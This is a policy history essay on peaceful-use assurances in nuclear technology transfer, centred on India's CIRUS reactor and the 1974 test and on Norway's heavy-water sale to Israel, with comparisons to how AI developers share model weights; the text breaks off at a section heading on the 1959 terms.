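# Peaceful-use assurances after technology transfer, and what they mean for sharing AI models

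## What a peaceful-use assurance is and how to tell whether it held

A peaceful-use assurance is a recipient's promise not to use a transferred technology for weapons or other military purposes. Since the 1950s, governments have asked for such promises when selling reactors, nuclear fuel and other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The supplier and the recipient may each be a state or a company. Diversion occurs when the recipient uses a transferred item for a purpose it promised to avoid.

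Companies that develop AI models now ask their users for something similar. Many use a licence or contract to attach an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and some of these policies forbid military work. These promises are a few years old, so there is little record to judge them by, but promises about reactors, heavy water, space rockets and microbial cultures go back much further, and some of them failed.

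### Where the nuclear promises came from

After the Second World War, US policy began from the view that promises of peaceful use would not be enough. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, a State Department plan for international control, described atomic energy for peace and for bombs as largely "interchangeable and interdependent". It concluded that no country could safely develop atomic power on its own, because even a mainly peaceful programme might yield material for bombs. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, Congress made the whole field secret that year and effectively banned exports.

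President Dwight Eisenhower reversed this. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissionable material to a bank run by an international agency, which would allot it to farming, medicine and electricity. He called it a "great virtue" of the plan that it could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection. The US assistance programme that followed was also named Atoms for Peace. The Arms Control Association attributes the reversal largely to the fear that Moscow would soon offer nuclear help of its own and win the credit. In August 1954 Congress changed the law so that US firms could export to countries that committed not to use the goods to develop weapons. Within about a year of the speech, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with more than two dozen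 countries, well before the proposed agency existed.

That agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United Nations approved it in October 1956 and it opened the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its statute gives it two somewhat conflicting jobs, spreading the use of nuclear energy and ensuring "so far as it is able" that its assistance does not further any military purpose. For the second job it applies safeguards, which are accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in declared use. It can also apply them to a sale between two states if both ask.

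The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made the peaceful-use promise general. It opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in March 1970 and had 191 parties by July 2022. The treaty's nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty also recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy. A party may leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their promises to suppliers have to be read deal by deal.

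### Why one reactor serves both purposes

A research reactor is a small reactor for experiments and for testing materials. Its fuel is uranium. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily and keeps the reaction going, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. When atoms split, they release neutrons. Some of these split more atoms, while uranium-238 absorbs others and turns into plutonium. Plutonium can fuel a reactor or form the core of a bomb.

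Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons down and absorbs very few of them, so a reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium. The reactor's owner therefore does not need to buy enriched uranium (uranium with a higher share of uranium-235) from a foreign seller who might refuse.

Every reactor of this kind makes some plutonium, whatever its owner intends. To extract it, the owner must chemically separate it from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists how long the fuel stays in the reactor as one difference between civil and military use. So a visitor learns little from looking at the building. The evidence is in the operating records and in what happens to the fuel.

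### Forms of the promise

The weakest assurance is only a written statement. The 1954 law required little more than this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, still relies on statements for dual-use equipment, though it words them more carefully. An older version of its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* calls for the buyer to declare how and where it will use the goods, and to give an assurance that neither the goods nor "any replica thereof" will be used for nuclear explosive activity. The replica clause is apparently there because a buyer could otherwise keep its promise about the original machine and use a copy for weapons. Even a bare statement has some value, because it gives the supplier grounds for complaint if the buyer breaks it.

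A promise is stronger if the supplier has the right to inspect. US policy in the 1950s "ordinarily" required recipients of American reactors or fissile material to set up accounting and inspection, send used fuel to US plants for processing, and eventually accept IAEA safeguards. The Arms Control Association judges that Washington did not enforce these rules strictly and that other suppliers were even less strict. One might expect this when the inspecting government also wants the sale and good relations with the recipient.

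Under outside safeguards, a third party does the checking. The IAEA's safeguards document of 1965, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), defines a safeguards agreement as a state's undertaking not to use certain items "to further any military purpose", together with the agency's right to observe whether the state complies. The right is only to observe. Inspectors may not direct a plant's staff, and the agency may not ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless its governing board explicitly decides to.

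The strongest form also gives the supplier a say over later use or a right to demand the goods back if the recipient breaks its promise. Current US law has both, in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Kerr and Nikitin (2026) summarise for Congress in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants American reactors or fuel must guarantee, unless the President grants an exemption, that nothing transferred will be used for any nuclear explosive device or any other military purpose. It must accept permanent safeguards on the goods, and it needs American consent before it reprocesses the fuel or passes anything on. If it sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of the equipment, the material and any plutonium made with them.

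The power to refuse consent is probably more useful than the power to demand return. A supplier can refuse consent before the plutonium exists in usable form, but it demands return after the explosion, when a government that has just tested a bomb would have to dismantle a radioactive reactor and send it back. Both powers also depend on the weaker forms of assurance, because a supplier that cannot see what happens will not know when to refuse consent or demand return.

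### Three ways to share an AI model

A developer decides whether to hand over a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

One way to share a model is to publish its weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence. Such models are called open-weight models. Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models, while OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run those two on isolated, classified networks with no usage policy to negotiate, so the government makes almost no promise that it could break. Where a licence does forbid military use, the developer has little beyond a legal claim if the recipient ignores it, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that licence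 terms are often hard to enforce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Recipients can also alter the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

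A second way is a negotiated contract with a named customer, which may list forbidden uses clause by clause. The developer at least knows who the recipient is, but its other powers depend on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, it can refuse service. If the customer holds a copy on its own closed network, the developer can only sue or withhold the next version.

The remaining way is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and runs the model as a service. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured access* (2022), proposing "arm's length, controlled interactions" with AI systems instead of an all-or-nothing choice about publication. A developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain observe that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses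 all of these powers over that copy. The nuclear equivalent would be a supplier that kept the reactor at home and ran experiments in it for foreign customers. Customers still receive the results, though, and may be able to use a model's answers for distillation, which means training another model on them to give it similar abilities.

The comparison between AI models and reactors has limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that model weights are more like encryption than centrifuges because anyone can copy the files instantly, and that closing access to them only moves the security problem somewhere less visible. It favors controlling the hardware instead. The contrast with weights seems right for reactors but less so for some other technologies, since microbial cultures also multiply and engineers carry what they have learned from one project to the next.

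### Five questions for any case

Whether an assurance held depends partly on what each side meant by "peaceful", and the nuclear texts set different limits. The IAEA's 1965 system rules out "any military purpose", while the safeguards agreements required by the NPT are meant to detect diversion to nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". A submarine reactor would breach the 1965 wording but not the NPT's. Article V of the NPT provides for peaceful nuclear explosions, used for digging, mining or research, and for sharing their benefits with non-nuclear-weapon states, but Article II forbids those states to own the devices. A supply contract that said only "peaceful" left open whether such explosions were allowed, and India called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful. With AI, the doubtful cases are more mundane, such as whether an army's translation or logistics work counts as military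 use.

Outside safeguards show a supplier only part of what was done with its technology. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, former IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could check only the facilities and materials Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* objects that the agency's own rules cover all material in all peaceful activities, so the limit seems to have come from practice more than from the text. One supplier's nuclear material is also interchangeable with another's, so the 1965 rules track quantities. A state may free safeguarded material by placing an equivalent amount of other material under safeguards. If a reprocessing plant cannot keep safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel apart, the state and the agency agree afterwards on which part of the output to count as safeguarded.

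It also matters whether the supplier could take back or cut off something the use depended on. A reactor that burns enriched uranium stops when deliveries stop, unless its owner can enrich uranium at home. The supplier can withhold much less from a country that has a heavy-water reactor and its own uranium. An AI developer can end access to a hosted model immediately, but once users have downloaded the weights, it can withhold only future versions.

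One test of an assurance is whether the supplier was willing to act on a breach. US law requires nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state to end if that state tests a nuclear device or materially violates its safeguards agreement. The President can waive this requirement by finding that ending exports would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or jeopardise national security. Kerr and Nikitin note that the waiver takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. A supplier that acts usually loses trade or an ally's goodwill, and it has to admit that its earlier trust was a mistake. An AI company deciding whether to cut off a large customer faces a commercial version of the same choice.

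Whether an assurance held depends partly on what the recipient kept after relations ended. Under the 1965 rules, safeguards on material could lapse when the agreement behind them expired. American law now requires perpetual safeguards, which strengthens the legal obligation, but inspectors still need the recipient to let them in. The recipient also keeps its trained people, whatever the agreement says. Similarly, an AI customer can keep copied weights and anything it has built from a model's answers.

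The recipient's motive underlies all five. The Arms Control Association faults American officials of the 1950s for focusing on the benefits of exports and giving too little thought to the security fears of recipient countries. A government that feels threatened will tend to interpret a vague clause in its own favour, and may accept losing fuel or aid to get a weapon. Motive also makes success hard to judge, because if a recipient never wanted a bomb, its good behaviour is weak evidence that the contract was a good one.

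### Three outcomes that people often confuse

Suppose a country buys a research reactor and promises to use it peacefully. If it then takes plutonium from that reactor's fuel and builds a bomb with it, it has broken the promise.

Suppose instead that the reactor stays in civilian use, but engineers who trained on it later design a second one at home for the weapons programme. The country has kept its promise, but the sale has still helped it towards a bomb. An assurance that covers replicas, or plants built with the supplier's technology, would make some of these cases breaches, but no clause will cover everything the engineers now know. The AI counterpart is a firm that uses a hosted model for permitted civilian work and later applies the methods it learned to a defence project with another model.

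In a third version, the agreement expires or the inspectors leave, and nobody outside can say where the plutonium went. The supplier can truthfully report that it has no evidence of diversion, but because it can no longer check, the report carries almost no information. Developers of open-weight models are in this position from the day of release, because a ministry that copies a model onto an isolated network sends nothing back to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models "in the wild" as research still to be done.

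## India's CIRUS reactor and the 1974 nuclear test

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had given India and that used American heavy water. India had promised both governments to use what they sent for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Its suppliers disagreed, and scholars still argue about whether India broke its promises.

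### The promises of 1956

*Canada's Re-Engagement with India* (Rubinoff, 2002) describes how Canada pressed the CIRUS reactor on a reluctant India in 1955 through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme for Asia. The Canadian cabinet barely discussed the offer. Ministers hoped to strengthen Canada's friendship with India, pre-empt the Soviet Union and show off Canadian engineering. They also assumed that India, which opposed nuclear weapons, would see nuclear matters as Canada did.

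Canada and India signed the agreement on 28 April 1956. According to the archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would provide a reactor of its NRX type, pay the costs that arose outside India, and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials. In return, India agreed to use the reactor for "peaceful purposes only". The agreement left the two governments to settle the fuel supply before start-up.

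The reactor also needed heavy water, and Canada had little to spare. Canada quietly turned to the United States, which supplied almost twenty tonnes, the historian Robert Anderson found from Canadian and American files (*Slow Release*). American officials later disagreed about the date of the contract. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable by David Schneider (1974), then deputy head of the embassy in New Delhi, put it in 1956. A State Department (1970) telegram to the same embassy gave 16 March 1960, about the time the water went into the reactor. The telegram quotes a clause that barred India from reselling the water and allowed its use only in India, for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

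Neither promise defined "peaceful". The American clause restricted only the water and did not mention the plutonium the water would help to make.

### A fuel deal without inspectors

CIRUS started up in 1960 and reached full power in 1963. The IAEA existed by then, but the 1956 agreement predated it and did not oblige India to admit its inspectors. Canada's last chance to add some form of checking was over the reactor's fuel supply.

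The outcome was a letter of 6 February 1960 from Canada's High Commissioner to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, which both governments wanted to keep quiet. That April a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, let American officials in Washington read it but not keep a copy. The State Department's record of the meeting, *Safeguards* (1960), lists the terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium from them, only for peaceful purposes. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and carry out its own inspections. If Canada asked for a joint audit, the two sides would write the report together.

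The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, this was impossible because Indian and Canadian fuel elements would sit in the same core and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which. India could therefore offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price, and Canada had first refusal, for peaceful uses only, on any that India did not want to keep. Substituting equal amounts is a reasonable way to handle plutonium that can't be traced to its source, and the IAEA's 1965 rules used the same idea. But under the IAEA rules an inspector checks the quantities, while under this arrangement India did the counting and chose how much to sell.

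The American official told Williamson that the letter meant Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson, speaking off the record, did not defend the letter. He said that Lorne Gray of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state reactor company, had negotiated the original arrangement with Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, and that Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. By the time safeguards came up, Canada was too deeply involved to insist. If Canada had refused India's terms, India might have finished the reactor alone and loaded it with Indian fuel. Canadian officials feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's reputation. The American replied that when the United States sold fuel under an old agreement, it tried to add any safeguards the agreement lacked.

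Canada tightened its terms for the next sale, but the terms for CIRUS did not change. Canada's 1963 agreement with India on the Rajasthan power station, as amended, restricted the plutonium made there to peaceful purposes, and under a later agreement among Canada, India and the IAEA, the agency applied safeguards.

### Signs in the fuel

India needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from CIRUS's spent fuel. According to a background article on RallyPoint, it commissioned one in 1964 at Trombay, also the reactor's site. Paul Leventhal worked for the Senate committee that investigated the affair. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005), he says the committee learned that a secret consortium of American and European companies had supplied the plant, which Indian and American documents called indigenous.

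Evidence that CIRUS was making plutonium fit for bombs appeared early. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up forms of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design, so a weapons programme takes its fuel out early. According to IBTimes UK, a 1964 State Department report noted that India was changing the core as often as every six months. Citing declassified telegrams, Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that Canadian experts who visited in June 1968 found fuel so lightly irradiated that its plutonium was weapons-grade, and estimated that India could make up to 12 kilograms a year. That would be enough for at least one bomb a year.

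So the suppliers had fair warning six years before the test, but India had not broken any of their rules. A research reactor may change its fuel often for innocent reasons, and neither promise limited how long the fuel stayed in the reactor or what India did with separated plutonium, provided the purpose was peaceful.

### What counted as a peaceful explosion

India's case depended on the idea that a nuclear explosion could itself be a peaceful use. Governments took this idea seriously in the 1960s. From 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran Project Plowshare, which set off nuclear devices to see whether they could dig craters or release natural gas. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also treated such explosions as a benefit to be shared.

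During the treaty negotiations, India argued openly for a right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions. IDSA's *NPT@50*, from an Indian defence institute, describes how Indian negotiators treated these explosions as part of unrestricted access to civilian nuclear energy, while the American side stressed the danger. The treaty did not grant this right, and India did not sign it. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of the Indian programme, covers these years in a chapter called "The Plowshare Loophole". Sarkar argues more broadly that India's nuclear leaders deliberately left it unclear which of their technologies were civilian, because the ambiguity helped them resist foreign regulation and critics at home.

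The United States replied that a nuclear device for digging a harbour is also a bomb. In a 1970 telegram, the State Department argued that nobody could technically distinguish the two, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other. This seems right as physics but is weaker as a reading of the contracts. Canada and India signed a year before Plowshare, the American program for peaceful nuclear explosions, began, and the negotiators probably did not consider such explosions at all.

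American practice also gave India an argument. In July 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground weapons tests, and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Indian newspapers took this as support for their government's distinction between peaceful explosions and weapons tests. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* told diplomats to answer that the separate agreement was meant to stop two advanced nuclear powers from disguising weapons tests as engineering, whereas a country at an early stage would learn about weapons from any explosion, whatever its motives. That is a sound reason to deny peaceful explosions to newcomers, but it also means that "peaceful" meant different things in practice for different countries, which was India's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

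### Warnings before the test

The United States told India how it interpreted the peaceful-use assurance more than three years before the 1974 test. In October 1970 the State Department decided that silence would be dangerous, because if India used American-assisted plutonium for a peaceful explosion and the United States objected only afterwards, India could fault it for never having spoken up, according to the State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970). ("GOI" is the Government of India and "PNE" a peaceful nuclear explosion.) On 16 November 1970 the United States gave India a formal note that referred specifically to CIRUS and the heavy water. In it, the United States stated that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in an explosive for any purpose as peaceful use.

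Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop weapons, but that they were free to use the technology for "any peaceful purposes". The National Security Archive's *Canada “Unsettled” by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing “Nuclear Device”* interprets this reply as including explosives. Both governments now knew how the other interpreted the promise, but neither proposed to amend it.

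When India stopped publishing statistics on its plutonium production, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau responded by warning it directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device. Burr, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, a collection of declassified documents, contrasts this with the American protest, which went through diplomats. Rubinoff adds that Trudeau put the warning to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in writing and spelled out the consequences of developing nuclear weapons. Canada had more to withdraw than the United States because it was also the supplier at Rajasthan and a large aid donor.

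By 1972 both suppliers had good reason to fear that India would build a nuclear device. Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and that the missing amount could be, in words Schneider later quoted, "covered up as being in scrap or processing losses". Board officials also told the American embassy in Ottawa that India could build a device within a year. But Gray, who had struck the original bargain with Bhabha, had just returned from India believing that Homi Sethna, Bhabha's second successor, opposed a test and that there was "no chance" of one while Sethna and Gandhi were in office. The embassy's science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled Gray.

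The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to predicting what happened. In February 1972 it said India would probably describe a test as peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements, but it did not expect a decision for some time. According to a reconstruction by the historian George Perkovich that Burr cites, work on the components began that spring and Gandhi approved the final preparations in September.

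A firmer warning probably would not have stopped the test by itself. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, and the Nixon administration had sided with Pakistan in its 1971 war with India. The National Security Archive records that talks about an American or Soviet guarantee of India's security, which might have brought India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had failed. The State Department's analysts thought that prestige might be India's strongest incentive to test, and that a test would be popular at home. The American embassy in New Delhi thought outsiders could do nothing to change Indian policy, while the embassy in Ottawa thought pressure would make a test more likely.

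However, these assessments also conveniently excused the governments from trying. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, commissioned a study of how to respond to an Indian test. Officials delivered it in September 1972 and recommended several steps to avert or delay a test, but the study sat on his desk.

### Did India cheat?

Two hours after the explosion, the Indian foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called in Schneider, then in charge of the US embassy. Singh said that India had set off an implosion device more than a hundred metres underground to keep up with technology for uses such as mining and earth moving. He insisted that India remained absolutely committed against military use. In *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Schneider reported replying that the United States did not believe anyone could distinguish peaceful explosions from military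 ones.

That same day, Schneider and colleagues reviewed Indian officials' public statements. The officials had said only that studies were under way, without committing India to any course. A year earlier, Gandhi had told the public that India was studying peaceful uses, including "the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives". Schneider concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." This was one embassy's judgement, made within hours and about public statements only. Schneider also wrote in the cable that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, Washington had a problem with the Indian government over the heavy-water promise.

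The judgement also looks generous given Perkovich's dates. In May 1973, eight months after approving the final preparations for a test, Gandhi spoke of studies. Her statement was true but left out what Canada and the United States most wanted to know. In May 1974, Schneider could not have known about her approval.

Opinion is divided on whether India broke its agreements. Rubinoff holds that it broke none with Canada, and the Indian government has always said the same. Several Canadian ministers thought India had been duplicitous. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *CIRUS* (2005), treats the breach as clear and long past.

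For the 1974 test alone, the evidence seems to favour a real dispute over whether peaceful use included peaceful explosions. India had openly argued for such explosions for years and had told Washington that it did not accept the American reading. One party to a contract also cannot normally change its meaning by sending a note fourteen years later. However, India chose the one interpretation that let it build a bomb, knowing that both suppliers rejected it, and it produced little evidence that it planned to use explosions for excavation.

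India's later use of CIRUS is much harder to defend than the 1974 test. Lewis describes the reactor as the main source of plutonium for India's weapons until the larger Dhruva reactor took over in the 1980s, and reports an estimate that it made between a quarter and a third of the military stockpile. India tested again in May 1998 and this time declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. India could argue that the 1974 test kept its promise of "peaceful purposes only", but nobody has offered a reading of those words that covers warheads. Yet Canada and Congress responded more strongly to the 1974 test. Part of the reason must be that an explosion happens on a particular date, while plutonium builds up in a stockpile gradually and out of public view.

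### The reactors at Tarapur

India also had a US-supplied nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. It operated under safeguards, and the test plutonium did not come from there. Comparing Tarapur with CIRUS is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison, since the government, the scientists and the period were the same.

India had not wanted safeguards at Tarapur either. Sarkar found in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that France had offered reactors without them, and that India chose the partly safeguarded American reactors in 1963 because they came with a loan from the US Export-Import Bank. India would accept inspection if the financial terms were good enough and the supplier asked before the contract was signed. Canada had offered its reactor as a gift and asked for safeguards too late.

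It is tempting to conclude that inspection works, because India took the plutonium from the place the inspectors did not visit. The comparison supports something weaker. Tarapur differed from CIRUS in several ways at once:

| | CIRUS | Tarapur |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Canada, with US heavy water | United States |
| Outside inspection | None by the IAEA | Safeguards |
| Fuel | Natural uranium, which India could supply itself | Enriched uranium from the United States |
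| Normal use of the fuel | Short stays possible, giving weapons-grade plutonium | Long stays for electricity, giving plutonium less suited to bombs |
| Cost of a cut-off | Little, once the heavy water was in place | Loss of a working power station |

Any of these factors might have kept India from diverting material from Tarapur. A planner who wanted plutonium for a bomb would have preferred CIRUS even if neither site had been inspected. Because CIRUS was available, India never had to decide whether diversion from Tarapur was worth the risk, so the safeguards there were not seriously tested.

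The comparison shows that safeguards on a single plant may keep that plant's material out of a bomb, but they leave the country free to make the bomb with another plant. They also protect the supplier's reputation, which is how American officials first used them. After the test, a liaison officer from the US Atomic Energy Commission telephoned Leventhal and told him, "This is a Canadian problem, not ours." The officer said that the plutonium had come from the unsafeguarded, Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor and that Tarapur was clean.

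### Canada cuts off, Washington looks away

Canada's cabinet immediately and without dissent suspended nuclear cooperation with India and all aid except food and fertiliser. Foreign Minister Mitchell Sharp said that trust between the two countries was gone. For the next two years, though, the government looked for a way to resume cooperation. Anderson says it began renegotiating in early 1975 without telling its allies. Officials reached an agreement with India, and Trudeau strongly supported it. But Allan MacEachen, who had replaced Sharp, led the opposition in cabinet to a document his own department had written, and the cabinet rejected it. A few ministers who felt betrayed turned a temporary suspension into one that lasted more than thirty years.

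The American government had its own peaceful-use clause and a written warning on file, but it preferred not to invoke either. Anderson found that the State Department had instructions, probably from Kissinger, to avoid "needless criticism" of the test. Officials also struggled to find records of the heavy-water sale. They searched Washington in May and June 1974 and eventually found evidence in a cupboard at the New Delhi embassy.

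Some officials objected to staying silent. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* argued that Washington had warned India against "the very course of action" India had apparently taken, and that saying nothing now would undermine every similar agreement. Even so, it advised waiting to protest until India had given fresh assurances about Tarapur. This order makes sense given where the United States had leverage. Tarapur needed American fuel every year. The heavy water had been at CIRUS for fourteen years, and protesting about it could endanger the Tarapur assurance, which Washington still had some means to enforce.

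The staff paper calls the American role widely known and notes that Canadian officials had mentioned it publicly several times. That is hard to reconcile with Anderson's account, in which Canada waited months before confronting Washington. Congress, however, did not have the full story. When the Senate committee raised the matter in 1976, the State Department replied that the American water had leaked away at 10 per cent a year and was all gone after ten years, before India made the test plutonium. But a reactor that loses a tenth of its remaining water each year still has about 35 per cent after ten years. Canada told the committee that the true loss was under 1 per cent a year, and the reactor's design allowed for 0.3 per cent, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986). At those rates, more than nine-tenths of the original water would still have been in CIRUS.

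Anderson links Britain's muted reaction to the underground test it had just carried out in Nevada and to its efforts to get permission to fly Concorde over India. France's atomic energy agency congratulated its Indian counterpart by telegram, while the foreign ministry began renegotiating France's contracts with India.

### New rules for suppliers

The test changed the terms on which other countries could buy nuclear technology. Kissinger had discouraged criticism of India, but by late 1974 he was secretly negotiating to get exporters to adopt common rules. These talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975. Shared rules addressed a problem that had troubled the American official who read Canada's fuel letter in 1960. If one supplier relaxes its terms, manufacturers in other supplier countries press their governments to do the same.

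Congress, angry at what the Senate committee had uncovered, went further and passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, so a recipient had to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, including those it built itself. It also required American approval, case by case, before a recipient reprocessed spent fuel. Under the first rule, CIRUS would have been inspected as well as Tarapur. The second covers the reprocessing at Trombay, which neither 1956 promise had mentioned. Leventhal, who helped to draft the law, attributes it to CIRUS and says the Suppliers Group later adopted the same principles. His is a participant's account, and other worries of the 1970s, such as the sale of reprocessing plants, must have contributed.

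None of this stopped CIRUS. India kept the reactor running until 2010, half a century after it started, because it had its own uranium, the American heavy water, a reprocessing plant, and engineers whom Canada had trained at its Chalk River laboratory. India had begun to make heavy water at home in 1962, but never enough, and a shortage in the 1980s raised the question of whether it had diverted or secretly imported some. The cut-off hurt the civilian power programme, which lost much of its foreign help but kept the know-how. Most of India's power reactors in 2026 are heavy-water models of the Canadian type, and it is building more, as Reevely (2026) reports in *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada’s nuclear lab is helping*.

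### The exemption of 2008

The requirement for full-scope safeguards kept India out of nuclear trade as long as it had nuclear weapons. The administration of George W. Bush, which saw India as a partner against a rising China, decided that the drawbacks of excluding it were too great. Under a plan announced in March 2006, India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service.

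CIRUS was awkward for India to classify, because calling it military would have meant admitting that a reactor received for peaceful use was now used to make weapons. Leventhal wanted India to declare it civilian and put its plutonium under safeguards, or, since most of that was already in warheads, an equal amount from Dhruva. India had since refurbished the reactor and presumably replaced the heavy water with its own, but Leventhal argued that the original promise still applied and always would. Lewis thought the real issue was the size of the stockpile, because safeguards on CIRUS and Dhruva would have capped India's production of plutonium for weapons. Washington chose to set the dispute aside, as Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy* reported at the time.

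In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope rule. Suppliers could now sell India fuel and reactors for the plants on the civilian list, while India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. Supporters could point out that more Indian reactors came under inspection than before. Critics such as Leventhal had warned that other governments would see that they could wait out the penalty. Both seem to be right, and which point matters more depends largely on whether other countries could expect the same treatment, which a smaller country with no strategic value to Washington probably could not.

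Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with India in June 2010. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said that there was "absolutely no scope whatsoever" for India to use the materials or equipment for unintended purposes, according to The Express Tribune. Australia agreed in 2014 to sell uranium to India but delayed exports over the risk of weapons use. The two prime ministers did not sign the arrangement that lets exports begin until July 2026, as Graham-McLay (2026) reports in *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate*. Safeguards can track Australian uranium into a civilian reactor, but they cannot stop India from sending the domestic uranium this frees up to a military one.

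## Norway's heavy water and Israel's Dimona reactor

When Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959, it obtained a promise of peaceful use and a written right to inspect, which Canada had lacked for CIRUS. Norway inspected once, before the Dimona reactor had started, and did not ask to do so again until 1987, by which time Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for about twenty years.

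Much of the English-language record comes from Gary Milhollin, an American law professor who campaigned on the matter as director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. He also wrote the 1986 *Foreign Policy* article on CIRUS's heavy water. His dates and figures mostly agree with historians' and newspapers' accounts, but other sources contradict him on several points, including the extent of Norway's right to inspect.

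### Why Israel bought from Norway

From 1955, Ernst David Bergmann, chair of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, wanted 20 tonnes of heavy water at a low price and, if possible, without safeguards. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents, Israel approached both the United States and Norway in early 1956. American officials replied that a reactor able to produce plutonium required stricter controls, and Israel dropped its American request. In October 1957, it signed a secret agreement with France for a large reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. The reactor would use natural uranium, so it needed heavy water, and Norway was the only available seller besides the United States.

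Norwegian officials suspected that the heavy water was not for purely civilian use. According to declassified papers described in Freytag's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*, Hans Engen, state secretary at the Foreign Ministry, asked why Israel would pay twice the American price. He answered that Israel wanted to avoid American inspection, and that its choice made no sense if its aims were purely civilian.

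Others in Norway were keen to sell, including Gunnar Randers, who directed the country's Institute for Atomic Energy. He hoped the deal would open the world market to Noratom, a new company that exported nuclear goods. In *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey*, the Norwegian historian Forland (1997) thinks Randers would probably have sold without conditions if the Americans had not objected. The Foreign Ministry insisted on controls, and after long talks Israel accepted them.

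### The terms of 1959

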